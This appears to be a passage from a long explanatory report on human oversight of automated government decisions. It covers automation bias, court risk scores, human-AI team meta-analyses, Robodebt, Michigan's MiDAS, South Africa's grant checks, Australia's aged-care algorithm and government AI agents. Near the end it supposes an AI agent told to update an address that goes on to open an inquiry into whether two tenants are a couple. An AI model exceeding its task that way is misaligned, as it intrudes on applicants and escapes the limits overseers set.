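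Wagner, Kuebler and Zalnieriute (2025), in *Humans in the loop*, ask whether reviewers get enough time and data, and what options they have besides approving a recommendation. According to AUTO-WELF (2025), a research project on automation in welfare services, new systems often come with changes to caseworkers' tasks and responsibilities. In a commentary on US policy, *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, the social psychologist Spatola (2026) argues that relying on the machine becomes a rational choice when staff face productivity targets and have little time.

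Public descriptions of a system rarely cover any of this. In its algorithm register, for instance, a Dutch city explains that caseworkers have discretion over the final decision when they use Avola, a program that applies written rules on welfare eligibility. For *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance*, De Troya, Enbergs and colleagues (2026) asked eight municipal staff, ombudsmen and campaigners to map how the system works in practice. The group identified dangers that the register alone would not have revealed, including wrongful refusals that applicants could not contest.

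The two explanations lead to different remedies. If the problem is mainly how officials think, giving them more time may achieve little. If it is mainly their working conditions, the same person might review well in one office and badly in another. The evidence supports both explanations to some extent. The hotline staff in Allegheny County, who had good records and experience of working unaided, caught many mistakes. But biased advice still swayed the professionals in the Joint Research Centre's experiment, who had no queue and no supervisor to fear.

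### What helps a reviewer, and what doesn't

An agency can ask officials to reach a preliminary decision before they see the recommendation. Green cites two experiments in which this kind of prompt improved how people used algorithmic advice. A preliminary decision gives officials their own view to compare with the system's, which is roughly what the hotline staff had. It also leaves a record of how often the advice changed their minds. But officials may become attached to a prejudiced first impression, and the Dutch police study suggests that they would then follow the advice only when it matched that impression.

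Explanations of an algorithm's recommendations help less than their popularity suggests. Green cites studies in which they did not help people use predictions better, and others in which they made people trust wrong recommendations more. In one case, the explanations had nothing to do with how the algorithm worked. Explanations had no effect on trust among the Dutch police officers, and the plus and minus signs used as explanations in the Joint Research Centre's experiment did not stop participants from following sexist advice. Spatola, citing a Stanford University analysis, adds that explanations reduce over-reliance only under certain conditions, especially when checking the explanation is easier than doing the task and people have a reason to check.

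A useful explanation might be "the claim says two children, but the school register lists one", which an official can check in a minute. Checking a list of 15 weighted variables is probably not worth the effort. De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest that explanations could have either helped or harmed in Allegheny County. Staff who saw the tool's inputs might have spotted the zeros, or they might have trusted the neat list and stopped looking at the original records.

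Training reduces automation bias somewhat but doesn't eliminate it, and neither do explicit instructions to verify the system's output. Much of this evidence dates from 2010 or earlier. More recently, Spatola found that people came to rely more on an assistant that gave direct answers than on one that helped them think a problem through. When the assistant later gave wrong guidance, those who had come to rely on it missed even obvious errors. A course in the first week is unlikely to prevent a habit that forms over the following months. Regular practice on cases without a recommendation seems more promising, since it would preserve the skill that the hotline staff already had, but it still needs testing.

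Time pressure and complex tasks can make officials rely too much on recommendations, so giving them more time should help. None of these studies establishes how much time is enough, and the answer surely differs between a late tax return and a report of child abuse. *Computer Says No* (2021), a paper on responsibility in organisations that use decision software, cites research showing that a lighter mental load reduces automation bias. An agency may be able to lighten that load by simplifying a cluttered screen as well as by hiring staff.

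The same paper notes that people who feel accountable for their decisions examine them more thoroughly. This effect depends on what they have to account for. Britain's Home Office uses a tool called Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases, which recommends cases for officials to act on. According to documents that the campaign group Privacy International obtained and publicised in 2024, officials must give a written explanation if they reject a recommendation but not if they accept it.

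Suppose an official has 60 recommendations to review in a working day of seven and a half hours, and must spend five minutes writing an explanation for each one she rejects. If she rejects 12, she spends an hour writing that she could have spent on other work by accepting them all. Requiring a five-minute explanation for every case would remove this incentive to accept, but the writing would take five hours and leave her only two and a half minutes to examine each case. A one-minute note on every case, naming the fact that decided it, would take one hour in total, and she would spend the same time writing whether she accepted or rejected a recommendation.

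Making one decision take more work than the other can be deliberate and reasonable. Allegheny County made it harder to ignore a high score than to act on it because it wanted to protect children, and staff still declined many investigations. But if an immigration tool recommends pursuing someone's removal, the extra work falls on the official who wants to leave that person alone. Green lists written justifications and supervisors' approval among the measures that researchers still need to evaluate, so the size of their effect on decisions is unknown. The Home Office could measure it cheaply by requiring some offices to give reasons for both accepting and rejecting recommendations, then comparing the results with those of other offices.

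### When the reviewer reads a summary

Most of this research concerns scores or proposed answers that officials can compare with the file. Language models can also summarise the file or draft the decision. A reviewer who relies on the summary may never see evidence in the file that contradicts it.

In *Evaluating gender bias in large language models in long-term care* (2025), Sam Rickman of the London School of Economics tested language models' summaries of care notes. He took the case notes of 617 people who received adult social care from a London council, created versions that differed only in the person's gender, and had several models summarise them. Google's Gemma model tended to describe men's health problems in stronger terms than women's. In one pair of summaries based on the same notes, it described a man as having a complex medical history and poor mobility, and a woman as independent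 despite her limitations. Meta's Llama 3 showed no such difference.

A social worker who read only the second summary might reasonably offer less care. She would not be rejecting evidence or following a recommendation, and nothing on the page would look wrong. Rickman could see the problem because he had both versions, but a reviewer has only one. He tested only the summaries, so it is unclear how many social workers would have gone back to the notes.

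The Home Office has tried a similar tool to summarise transcripts of asylum interviews. Its 2025 evaluation found that the tool saved caseworkers an average of 23 minutes per case, but that 9% of the summaries were inaccurate or lacked references to the transcript. Staff removed these summaries from the pilot. In everyday use, the caseworker would have to find such errors, and reading the whole transcript to do so could use up much of the time saved.

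Drafts can also make it easier to agree than to disagree. An official can accept a draft refusal letter by signing it, but may have to write a new letter to reach the opposite decision. This imbalance resembles the one in the Home Office's prioritisation tool, even if no manager intended it. A finished draft is also much more like a direct answer than like help with thinking, so Spatola's results suggest that officials would rely on drafts more over time. Direct evidence about officials who review drafts is scarce.

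Some of the older remedies need adapting. An official cannot judge a case before seeing the system's output if that output is how she learns about the case. She would have to read at least the key documents first, then use the summary to check whether she had missed anything. This takes up some of the time the summary was meant to save, so an agency might reserve it for refusals and other decisions that can do serious harm. In other cases, linking each statement in the summary to the relevant passage would make checking quicker, but it wouldn't help her find facts the summary left out.

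## Does human discretion make the outcomes better or worse?

An official who corrects some of a system's mistakes may add others. To find out whether discretion helps overall, researchers compare decisions made by the official alone, by the system alone, and by the official with the system's advice. Much of the evidence comes from American courts, where judges often see a risk score when they decide whom to release before trial or how long to imprison someone.

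*Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2019) describes a 2018 simulation by Kleinberg and colleagues in which an algorithm alone decided whom to detain before trial. They estimated that it could cut crime by up to 24% without increasing the jail population, and also narrow racial gaps. But courts have generally given risk scores to judges, who make the final decision. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre, 2026), a review of this research, concludes that such aids have so far had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions.

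### Nobody sees what a detained defendant would have done

If a judge detains a defendant, nobody learns whether the defendant would have missed a court date or committed a crime if released. Unnecessary detentions therefore never appear in the records as mistakes. When a judge detains someone the algorithm would have released, the records also don't show how that person would have behaved after release. Statisticians call this the *selective labels problem*. Studying only the released defendants doesn't solve it, because the judge may have chosen them for reasons missing from the data.

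An experiment can get around part of the problem, as Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024) show in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* Suppose a court handles 2,000 cases and shows the judge a risk score in a random half of them. The figures are invented:

| Per 1,000 defendants | Judge alone | Judge with score |
|---|---:|---:|
| Released and behaved | 600 | 615 |
| Released and offended | 150 | 145 |
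| Detained, outcome unknown | 250 | 240 |

Nobody can count the detained defendants who would have behaved if released. But because defendants were assigned to the two groups at random, about the same number in each would have behaved. With the score, the judge released 15 more defendants who behaved, so she must have needlessly detained 15 fewer. She also released five fewer who went on to offend. The score therefore prevented 20 mistakes per 1,000 cases, even though the total number of mistakes is unknown.

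This method gives only a range of possible results for the algorithm alone, because no court let the algorithm decide a group of cases. Judges detained some people whom the algorithm would have released. Researchers calculate one end of the range by assuming that all of these people would have behaved if released, and the other end by assuming that none of them would have.

Mistakes are also hard to define. A judge may spare a 19-year-old from prison because she thinks him less to blame, even though she knows that young people reoffend more often. A study that measures only reoffending will count her decision as a bad prediction.

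### A randomised trial in Wisconsin

Ben-Michael and colleagues applied their method to a trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, using interim data on 1,891 cases. In a random half of first hearings, the judge saw the Public Safety Assessment, which scores a defendant's risk from age and criminal history. A formula turned the scores into a recommendation to require cash bail or release the defendant without a deposit.

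The judge's decisions matched the recommendation in 70% of cases when she had not seen it, and in about 76% when she had. Her error rate did not change significantly. An earlier analysis by Imai and colleagues, *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020), also found little overall effect. The score may have made decisions more lenient for women and stricter for men rated as risky, but it had no substantial impact on racial differences.

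The system alone would have done worse than the judge. It recommended cash bail in 36% of cases, whereas she imposed it in 25%, and many of the extra people required to pay would have behaved anyway. This conclusion depends partly on how bad it is to demand bail unnecessarily. If the aim is to prevent missed court dates, the evidence clearly favours the judge only if a needless demand is considered at least 1.63 times as bad as a missed date. If the aim is to prevent violent crime, the evidence favours her even if a needless demand is considered only about a third as bad as a crime.

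Ben-Michael and colleagues also gave the score's inputs to the language model Llama 3 and asked it to decide. It was harsher than the judge too, and less accurate. Today's models are far more capable, so this result is weak evidence of how they would do. But a better model would still have only the same dozen facts about each person, and those may not predict behaviour very well. In Virginia, Stevenson and Doleac found that even under ideal conditions, predictions explained less than 3% of the variation in reoffending.

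### Most judges did worse than the algorithm

The Wisconsin result seems to conflict with a larger study, *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023), which examined 37,855 bail cases and 62 judges in a large mid-Atlantic city. The judges saw an algorithm's recommendation and overrode it in 18% of cases. They detained 12% of the people recommended for release and released more than half of those recommended for detention.

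A judge who detains more people will usually see less misconduct, whether or not she is good at predicting it. Angelova and her co-authors therefore compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. For a judge who released 85% of her defendants, they asked how many people would have missed court or been arrested again if the algorithm had released the 85% with the lowest risk scores.

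The researchers estimated the missing outcomes by relying on the court's rota, which assigned defendants to judges almost at random. Some judges released nearly everyone with a score below a certain level, and their cases show how such people behave when free. The researchers extrapolated from the pattern across all the judges to estimate what would have happened if every such defendant had been released.

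The judges' overrides raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points compared with following the algorithm at the same release rates. About 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm, while the other 10% did better. Of all the judges, 69% did worse than if they had released the same number of people at random.

The comparison with chance is less certain than the comparison with the algorithm because it relies on an estimate that 14.7% of all defendants would have committed misconduct if the court had released everyone, against 15.9% of those it actually released. The standard error of that estimate is one percentage point, although another method of extrapolation gave a lower estimate of 13.5%. Releasing everyone would have lowered the rate of misconduct among released defendants but raised the number who committed it from about 13 to 15 per 100 defendants.

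The two studies are easier to reconcile if we separate the algorithm's ranking of defendants from its cut-off for detention. In Wisconsin, "the system alone" meant following recommendations based on a strict cut-off. In the mid-Atlantic city, the researchers had the algorithm release as many people as each judge did, so they tested only whether it ranked defendants better. An algorithm can rank defendants well but recommend detaining too many of them because its cut-off is too strict. The agency can then change the cut-off, which may do more good than asking judges to correct the score one defendant at a time.

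### Judges with other aims, and judges who fear blame

Virginia began using risk scores in sentencing in the early 2000s to keep low-risk, nonviolent offenders out of prison. Stevenson and Doleac compared otherwise similar offenders with scores just above and below the cut-off. The guidelines recommended an alternative to prison for those just below it, who were 6 percentage points less likely to be incarcerated and received sentences about 23% shorter. The score influenced judges, even though they followed fewer than half of its recommendations for an alternative.

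One study compared how sentencing changed for offenders who received scores and for those who did not. Overall imprisonment of nonviolent offenders stayed the same, reoffending did not clearly fall, and judges seemed to use the scores less over time.

One reason is that judges were lenient with young people. Youth is among the best predictors of crime, so young defendants had high scores, but judges have traditionally treated youth as a reason for a milder sentence. The scores raised young defendants' chance of imprisonment by 4 percentage points relative to older defendants. The increase would have been 15 points if judges had always followed the scores. In the journal version of their paper, Stevenson and Doleac (2024) add that strictly following the scores would have reduced imprisonment overall.

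Judges' discretion therefore kept Virginia from reducing imprisonment as much as it wanted, but it spared many young people. Whether that was a good trade depends on how much youth should excuse, which the legislature could have decided openly instead of leaving it to each judge. The Virginia result also weakens simulations like the one by Kleinberg and colleagues, because some of the apparent errors that an algorithm would remove may be deliberate.

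Judges also respond to advice for reasons other than the information it provides about a defendant. Kentucky's judges could already see risk predictions before June 2011, when a new law added a recommendation not to require money bail from people at low or moderate risk. Albright (2025) estimates in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* that the recommendation alone increased lenient decisions by 30 to 40% in borderline cases. Since the predictions had not changed, Albright suggests that the recommendation protected judges from blame if a released defendant committed a crime.

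Fear of blame can also push judges to follow algorithmic recommendations. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024) found that judges up for re-election were much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote. Afterwards they returned to their usual behavior, and misconduct hardly changed throughout. Scrutiny did not make these judges more careful, though it may have that effect on officials in other settings.

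### When is a combination better than either alone?

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combines the results of 106 experiments from various settings. Most of the experiments involved choosing between fixed options. The paper measures differences in *Hedges' g*, which is the gap between two averages divided by the typical spread of the results. A value of 0.2 is considered small and 0.5 medium.

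People with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64), but worse than either people alone or AI alone, whichever did better (*g* = −0.23). Both findings come from the same experiments, so a vendor could truthfully quote only the first. The second comparison is slightly biased against the combination, because the better performer is picked after the results are known, and in a small experiment its lead is partly luck.

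The result depended heavily on who was better at the task. If people alone outperformed the AI, the combination beat both (*g* = 0.46). If the AI was better, adding a person made the result worse than the AI's own (*g* = −0.54). One experiment used the same design for several tasks:

| Correct answers | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
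| Identifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task are also better at judging when to trust the machine. Giving staff the final say therefore tends to reduce accuracy in the situation Green criticised, where an agency buys a system because it predicts better than its staff do.

The same team has since repeated the analysis for generative AI, using AI agents to find the studies and extract the figures. The October 2026 results in *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) draw on 420 papers, almost none of which were in the earlier analysis. People with AI again did better than people alone (*g* = 0.53) but worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI (*g* = −0.35). The second figure comes from only 171 of the 1,955 measured effects because few researchers tested the AI by itself.

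Many of these papers must have tested models weaker than today's, since experiments and peer review take time. If models keep improving and officials do not, the earlier analysis suggests overrides will reduce accuracy more. However, experimenters usually give people and AI the same material, whereas an official can phone a claimant or notice that a defendant is ill.

Dividing the work between people and software looks more promising than having a person check a finished answer. For example, software might compare a claimant's stated income with tax records while an official finds out who lives in the household. In the 2026 analysis, experiments in which people and AI handled different parts of a task had better results on both comparisons. Vaccaro and colleagues caution that this does not prove the division of work caused the improvement, because those experiments may have differed in other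 ways too.

### Would less discretion protect minorities?

Zarsky makes a moral case for limiting officials' discretion. On Philosophical Disquisitions, Danaher sets it out roughly as follows:

1. Other things being equal, it is better if public decisions do not target particular groups arbitrarily and unfairly.
2. Decisions guided by automated prediction are less likely to do this than decisions guided by people.
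3. Therefore, other things being equal, it is better for automated prediction to guide public decisions.

The second premise draws on psychological research into unconscious prejudice. Zarsky also suggests that majorities may dislike data mining partly because, unlike some alternatives, it does not shift risks and burdens onto weaker groups. A critic should therefore compare an algorithm with what the agency would otherwise use rather than with a perfectly fair official.

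People can be unfair. Arnold, Dobbie and Hull estimate that two-thirds of the gap between white and Black defendants' release rates in New York City comes from judges treating people of similar risk differently. They find evidence of both racial bias and *statistical discrimination*, judging individuals by the average of their group.

Data from Kentucky give some support to the claim that a machine would be fairer. If judges had always followed the new recommendation, white defendants would have been 3.3 percentage points more likely than Black defendants to get lenient bail, but the actual difference was 9.3 points. Yet before judges had the recommendation, they treated Black and white defendants with low or moderate scores about equally. The gap appeared mainly because judges who saw more Black defendants followed the recommendation less often. Giving officials advice they may ignore can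 therefore be less fair than either giving them no advice or removing their discretion, and Zarsky's argument supports only removing their discretion.

The evidence from Virginia is harder to fit with Zarsky's expectation that automation will protect "weaker groups". Stevenson and Doleac found no statewide change in racial disparities, but disparities widened in the courts where judges responded most to the risk score. Judges there were more lenient towards white defendants with high scores than towards Black defendants with the same scores. This counts against discretion, but simulations suggest that following the score fully might also have widened the racial gap slightly. Young defendants, surely one of the weaker groups, were better off because judges departed from the score.

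Danaher first replies that the second premise may be false, because the data may come from biased human policies. Court algorithms usually leave out race but count earlier convictions, which partly reflect where the police patrol and whom prosecutors charge. The court studies, like Amsterdam's fairness tests, treat officials' judgements as the truth. They count a new arrest as misconduct, so if the police arrest Black people more readily for the same behaviour, an algorithm that predicts arrests will look fairer than it is.

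Danaher also doubts that other things are equal, since people may be unable to understand the process that makes decisions about them. Zarsky could answer that agencies should use interpretable models. But Danaher thinks this may let prejudice back in, because the more people can understand and shape a process, the more their biases can affect it.

The tension here comes more from the power to shape a process than from understanding it. The risk score in the mid-Atlantic city adds up points for known factors, and a judge can read the list but can't change the points for an individual defendant. Any prejudice in the choice of factors is in one place, so a critic can find it more easily than the prejudices of 62 judges, which are spread over thousands of decisions.

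### What the better judges did differently

In the mid-Atlantic city, Angelova and colleagues found that the more accurate judges overrode the algorithm about as often as the less accurate ones, and for people who looked similar on paper. The more accurate judges also tended to have smaller racial gaps between defendants of equal risk, so their accuracy did not come at the expense of fairness.

The difference seems to come from *private information*, facts that the judge has and the algorithm does not use. To test this, the researchers built a second algorithm that imitated the judges' decisions from the facts that the risk score used. The stronger judges did better than their imitation, so the other information they used improved their decisions. The weaker judges did worse than theirs, so they would have made better decisions by mechanically applying their own habits.

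In a survey, the stronger judges said they gave more weight to mental health, substance abuse and financial resources when setting money bail. The weaker judges gave more weight to demographic factors such as race. They also gave too much weight to factors that predict little, such as an address in another state.

Consistency mattered too. After handling a case in which someone on pretrial release was arrested for a serious violent crime, the weaker judges became much more likely to detain low-risk people, even though the next defendants were no more dangerous than before.

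Ordinary feedback may not correct this. A judge may hear about a released defendant who commits a crime, but never about a detained one who would have behaved if released, so experience may teach her to be cautious without making her more accurate. In this city, years on the bench, party, sex and a law degree did not predict a judge's skill. Police work was the only background that did, and former officers were less likely to be among the stronger judges.

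However, judges who did badly compared with the algorithm in the first half of their cases tended to do badly in the second half as well. An agency might therefore want to let only its best officials override the system, but it would struggle to identify them. Even with about 600 cases per judge on average, the estimates were too imprecise to rate most judges individually.

Allowing overrides only for factors the score leaves out may be more practical. A judge could depart from the score because a defendant has a place in a treatment programme, which the score does not count, but not because she would weigh earlier arrests differently. None of these studies tested such a rule. The rule would also have stopped Virginia's judges from being lenient with young defendants because of their age, which the score already included.

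## What happens when no one examines the individual decision?

A judge who uses a risk score also sees the defendant in person. In tax and benefit cases, officials often never meet the person affected, and computers decide most Dutch tax returns without an official reading them. People can still control such a system, but only before it makes decisions, across many decisions at once, or after someone complains.

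### What people can still control

Germany's tax code combines several of these controls. Since 2017, a tax office may issue an income tax assessment automatically unless something in the case gives officials a reason to look at it. The code sets minimum requirements for the software that sorts the returns. The software must pick enough returns at random for a full check, and officials must examine the ones it flags as risky. Officials must also be able to select any other return for examination themselves, and the authorities must regularly review whether the sorting works.

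Taxpayers can also get an official's attention before the decision by using a field on the return for anything that doesn't fit the standard boxes. An entry there takes the return out of the automatic process. This takes very few resources and relies on the person most likely to know that the case is unusual. Without the field, the software can refer only the kinds of unusual case that a designer foresaw.

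Random checks find common faults quickly and rare ones slowly. If an agency issues 100,000 decisions a month and officials examine 500 of them at random, a fault that affects 2% of decisions will appear about ten times in the sample. A fault that affects 0.1% still harms 100 people a month, but there is a 61% chance that the sample includes none of their cases (0.999⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 0.61).

An agency can also set a *stop condition*, a result that halts the system until somebody has looked into it. For example, the system might stop if refusals double within a month, or if officials overturn one in ten of the decisions they sample. The agency can do this without knowing in advance what will go wrong, but somebody has to choose the limit, and managers who want to spend less on benefits may regard a jump in refusals as a success.

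The remaining controls, notice and appeal, depend on the person affected. People learn from the notice what the agency decided and which facts it relied on. They can appeal to have an official examine the case, perhaps for the first time.

Income tax suits automated decisions fairly well. Employers report much of the data independently, taxpayers can check the result against their own payslips, and the agency can usually correct a mistake with a refund before it does lasting harm. But a large volume of automated decisions does not prove that they are correct. In 2020, Sweden's National Audit Office examined automated decisions on income tax, parental benefit and learner's driving permits. It found that automation had made the work more efficient and the decisions more uniform, but that the agencies did too little to check whether the decisions were correct.

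### Automating only the approvals

An agency can let software approve cases and send every proposed refusal to an official. The hypothetical agency that flags 5,000 of its 100,000 claims could pay the other 95,000 automatically. It would lose money on the 1,000 wrong payments among them, but no one would be denied a benefit without an official seeing the decision. Britain handles Universal Credit advances in much the same way.

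Having officials examine every refusal takes little staff time only if refusals are rare. South Africa's Social Relief of Distress grant drew 14 million applications in March 2023, and the government approved 8.3 million of them. Spending ten minutes on each of the other 5.7 million would have taken officials 950,000 hours, or about 6,800 people working 140 hours each. An agency without that many staff might have officials examine only the refusals closest to the income limit, but then most refusals would again take effect without anyone examining them.

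The agency also has to decide what counts as a refusal. A computer may not record a demand for repayment, a penalty or a lower level of support as a refusal, even though each hurts the person who receives it. A safer rule would be to send an official every decision that leaves someone worse off than before or gives them less than they asked for.

### How Robodebt turned an average into a debt

Australia's Robodebt scheme automated decisions that such a rule would reserve for officials. From 2015, the welfare department compared the earnings people had reported each fortnight with their annual income in tax records. If the two differed and the person did not explain why, the software spread the annual income evenly over the fortnights and calculated a debt from the average.

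Suppose a simplified benefit pays A$550 a fortnight, less 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$100. A woman works for the first half of the year and claims nothing, then loses her job and receives the full benefit for the second half.

| Per fortnight | First 13 fortnights | Last 13 fortnights |
|---|---:|---:|
| Actual earnings | A$2,000 | A$0 |
| Averaged earnings | A$1,000 | A$1,000 |
| Benefit she received | none claimed | A$550 |
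| Benefit due on her actual earnings | none claimed | A$550 |
| Benefit due on the average | none claimed | A$100 |

With earnings of A$1,000, the benefit would be 550 − 0.5 × (1,000 − 100) = A$100. The software therefore calculates an overpayment of A$450 in each of the last 13 fortnights. The department demands A$5,850, although she reported all her earnings correctly and owes nothing.

The averaging works only if earnings are steady, and people often claim benefits because their earnings have just stopped. An official who read a few files would have noticed this. But at its height the automated scheme pursued about 20,000 discrepancies a week, roughly as many as staff had previously pursued in a year.

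When the Federal Court approved a class action settlement in 2021, it said the government had made about A$1.76 billion in invalid claims against some 433,000 people. The government had collected about A$751 million of that, and in September 2025 it agreed to pay victims a further A$475 million.

In July 2023, a Royal Commission, Australia's most powerful form of public inquiry, called Robodebt "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". Officials had received legal advice in 2014 that averaging would require a change in the law, yet the government introduced it without one. The scheme also reversed the burden of proof by making people find payslips from years earlier to disprove debts the department had never established. The commission heard from the families of people who had killed themselves after receiving debt notices.

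Human approval of the rule in advance therefore gave no protection. Senior people approved it although their own files contained advice that it was unlawful.

### Michigan treated silence as fraud

Michigan's unemployment agency used software to accuse people of fraud automatically. From October 2013 to August 2015, its Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) looked for discrepancies between claimants' and employers' reports. Like Robodebt, it sometimes created discrepancies by spreading a quarter's earnings evenly over the weeks.

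The system then sent the claimant a questionnaire, often to an online account that the person no longer used. If the claimant did not answer within ten days, the system could issue a finding of fraud. The penalty was up to four times the disputed sum, and the state could take it from wages and tax refunds. The agency had technically given notice, but it treated people who had never seen the questions as if they had no defence.

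State officials later reviewed 22,427 of the automated fraud findings and overturned 20,965 of them, or 93%. In a fuller review in 2017, 85% of the 40,195 findings made by the software alone were wrong, compared with 44% of the 22,589 findings in which staff had played some part. The difference suggests that staff stopped some false accusations, though they may also have received different kinds of cases. Either way, with 44% of its fraud findings wrong, the process involving staff is a poor model of human control.

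The state agreed in 2022 to pay US$20 million to settle a class action, and a court gave its final approval in January 2024.

### South Africa's bank check

The South African government introduced the Social Relief of Distress grant in May 2020 for adults aged 18 to 59 who cannot support themselves. About 8 million people receive R370 (about US$23) a month from it, according to *Decision on basic income support delayed until court ruling on SRD grant* (Damons, 2026).

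In *Institute for Economic Justice and Another v Minister of Social Development*, Judge Twala (2025) explained for the High Court that people have to apply online. Software compares their details with government records, such as those on tax, unemployment insurance and student aid. It also checks with their bank how much money they received that month. The income limit is R624. Under rules from April 2022, the bank's figure prevailed if it conflicted with the government's databases.

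Suppose a woman with no income receives R700 from her brother to buy medicine for their mother. She spends it the next day, but a check of her bank account has already put her over the income limit for a social grant. *Governments shouldn’t rely on AI to decide who gets a social grant* (2026), a Wits University article by the legal scholar Mark Gaffley, gives temporary loans and money received on someone else's behalf as examples of deposits that the system mistook for income.

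The National Treasury told the court that no other method could prove people's income as reliably, and that appeals would deal with wrongful exclusions. But applicants could appeal only online and could not submit new evidence, so the woman in the example could not have shown what the R700 was for. The government conceded during the case that this process was too narrow.

Nobody knows exactly how many people the checks wrongly excluded. The Institute for Economic Justice, a think tank that brought the case with the campaign group #PayTheGrants, collected affidavits from 79 applicants. The two organisations also cited a 2021 estimate by university researchers that outdated employment records could lead to 35% of eligible people being rejected, or about 4.5 million of 13 million. At the appeal hearing in 2026, they put the databases' error rate at 33% (Roberts, 2026).

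Another widely quoted number, the drop in approvals, is weaker evidence. Approvals fell from 10.9 million in March 2022 to 5.6 million in April, when the new rules began, and Gaffley attributes this to the updated digital process. But applications also fell, from 15.8 million to 8.1 million, so the government approved about 69% of them in both months. It had also lowered the income limit. The new rules may have kept many people from applying, which would not have triggered a stop condition based on the share of refusals.

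In January 2025, Twala accepted that a government needs safeguards when it pays out public money, but held that they must be reasonable and fair. The High Court struck down several regulations, including those authorising the automated bank and database checks. It ordered the government to accept applications in person, progressively increase the grant and raise the income limit in line with the cost of living.

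The government appealed, and the Supreme Court of Appeal heard the case on 25 August 2026. It had not ruled by 25 November, when Damons reported that the delay was also holding up the policy meant to replace the grant.

### Australian assessors who cannot change the result

Three years after the Robodebt inquiry, Australians were arguing about another formula that staff could not overrule. When an older person asks for government-funded help at home, an assessor interviews them and fills in a digital questionnaire, the Integrated Assessment Tool. One algorithm then sets the person's level of funding, and another sets their priority.

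Since 1 November 2025, when the Support at Home programn began, assessors have had to accept both results. The Medical Republic's *What are human assessors good for* reports that, according to a Senate hearing, the government decided in the lead-up to the 2024–25 budget to remove the override. An official still formally makes the decision but, according to an internal note in the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Documents related to the Integrated Assessment Tool* (2026), must follow criteria, methods or procedures that the rules prescribe.

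Healthed's *First Robodebt, now NDIS & aged care* rightly points out a difference from Robodebt, which sent debt notices without human involvement in individual cases. Here an assessor meets the person and supplies the answers the result depends on. By Baum and Laux's definition, the assessor is in the loop because the system cannot produce a decision without an assessment. But she has no power to replace a result she thinks is wrong.

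In October 2026 the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about federal agencies, found that the department had administered the system unreasonably. EconoTimes' *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions* (2026) reports that the department had also failed to comply with two of the Robodebt commission's recommendations. The commission had wanted people to be able to seek a review, get a clear explanation and see the rules behind a decision. It had also wanted an institution to check how agencies automate decisions. The Ombudsman did not test whether the tool's clinical results were right, so the share of wrong results is unknown.

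The department cited 22,000 live trials of the tool's questions in 2023, and more than 200,000 assessments in 2024–25 that it had used to revise the funding algorithm. The Ombudsman replied that the trials had involved earlier versions of the tool and earlier legislation. That may explain why Aged Care Guide, an information site, reported that the department never trialled the algorithm before introducing it. Testing the questions does not show whether the formula gives people the right amount of help.

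The government has a serious argument for standard rules. Money for aged care is limited, and assessors who can override the formula may treat similar people differently. According to Open Forum's *How computers decide who gets care*, the aged care minister, Sam Rae, has said that the previous system misallocated A$4 billion. But this argument is a stronger reason to monitor overrides than to forbid them. The department could record who overrides the formula and why, and correct assessors who do it too freely.

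Instead, the department let assessors reopen and amend finished assessments, a change that The Medical Republic's *IAT ‘fix’ labelled workaround as DoHDA adds post-assessment editing* describes as a workaround. This is useful if an assessor made a mistake in an answer. But if the answers were right and the formula was wrong, the assessor could get a better result only by making the person look more ill than she is. The department would then have a false record and no sign that anyone had disagreed with the algorithm.

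Pressure for a real override grew during 2026. The Senate passed an opposition bill to restore it, though the governing Labor party voted against the bill, and Rae promised to develop his own mechanism (Egan, 2026, *Backtracking Minister promises to act on human oversight of home care algorithm*). In November a parliamentary committee recommended that clinicians be able to override the algorithms (Cedar News, 2026, *Report finds Support at Home co-payments should be reviewed*). The government expects to open a review route in January 2027, but only for exceptional circumstances. The Ombudsman had recommended a broader power covering any result that is clinically inappropriate or not in the person's best interests.

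Australia's disability scheme, the NDIS, may be moving in the same direction. UTS (2026), a university in Sydney, warned that for automated decisions, a bill from June would remove the ordinary internal review by a more senior officer. The head of the agency could intervene instead, but would not have to. In immigration cases, where a similar override has replaced internal review, officials use it only in highly exceptional circumstances. The university's Human Technology Institute urged parliament to learn from the aged-care tool before expanding automation in the NDIS. In mid-August, SBS News expected the Senate to pass the reforms within days (*NDIS reforms set to become law*, 2026).

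### AI agents that handle a case from start to finish

Robodebt, MiDAS, the South African bank check and the aged-care tool all apply rules that people wrote, and all went wrong without machine learning. An AI agent instead uses a language model to decide which steps a case requires, and can then search registers, write to the applicant, and change records or issue documents.

Several governments have introduced or announced such agents. In September 2025, Ukraine added an assistant to its Diia portal that can issue an income certificate when a citizen asks for one in a chat. The following month, Abu Dhabi presented a service that can renew licences and pay recurring bills on a resident's behalf. Albania's plans went furthest. It named a system called Diella minister for public procurement, and its prime minister said Diella would gradually take over decisions on tenders.

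There is little evidence about results. The number of users or hours saved would not show how often an agent gets a case wrong, or whether anyone notices. The tasks also differ greatly. Issuing an income certificate means repeating what a register already contains, whereas awarding a contract means weighing price against quality and deciding whether to believe a bidder.

The most important limit on these agents is therefore the choice of task. An agency can also restrict which registers an agent may search, cap the payments it may make, list the decisions it must pass to an official and keep a log of every step. Someone who approves a written rule can work out its result for any case, but someone who sets an agent's permissions knows only what it cannot do, and so has less control. An agent told to update a claimant's address might find another tenant at the new flat and, unless its permissions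 prevent this, open an inquiry into whether the two are a couple. Officials who sample its work need to check the steps it took as well as the final decision.

An agent might also do better than a fixed rule. It could ask the South African woman what the R700 was for and read her brother's message about the medicine. The bank check could not ask, and hiring enough officials to do so would have been very expensive.

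### Why appeals catch only some errors

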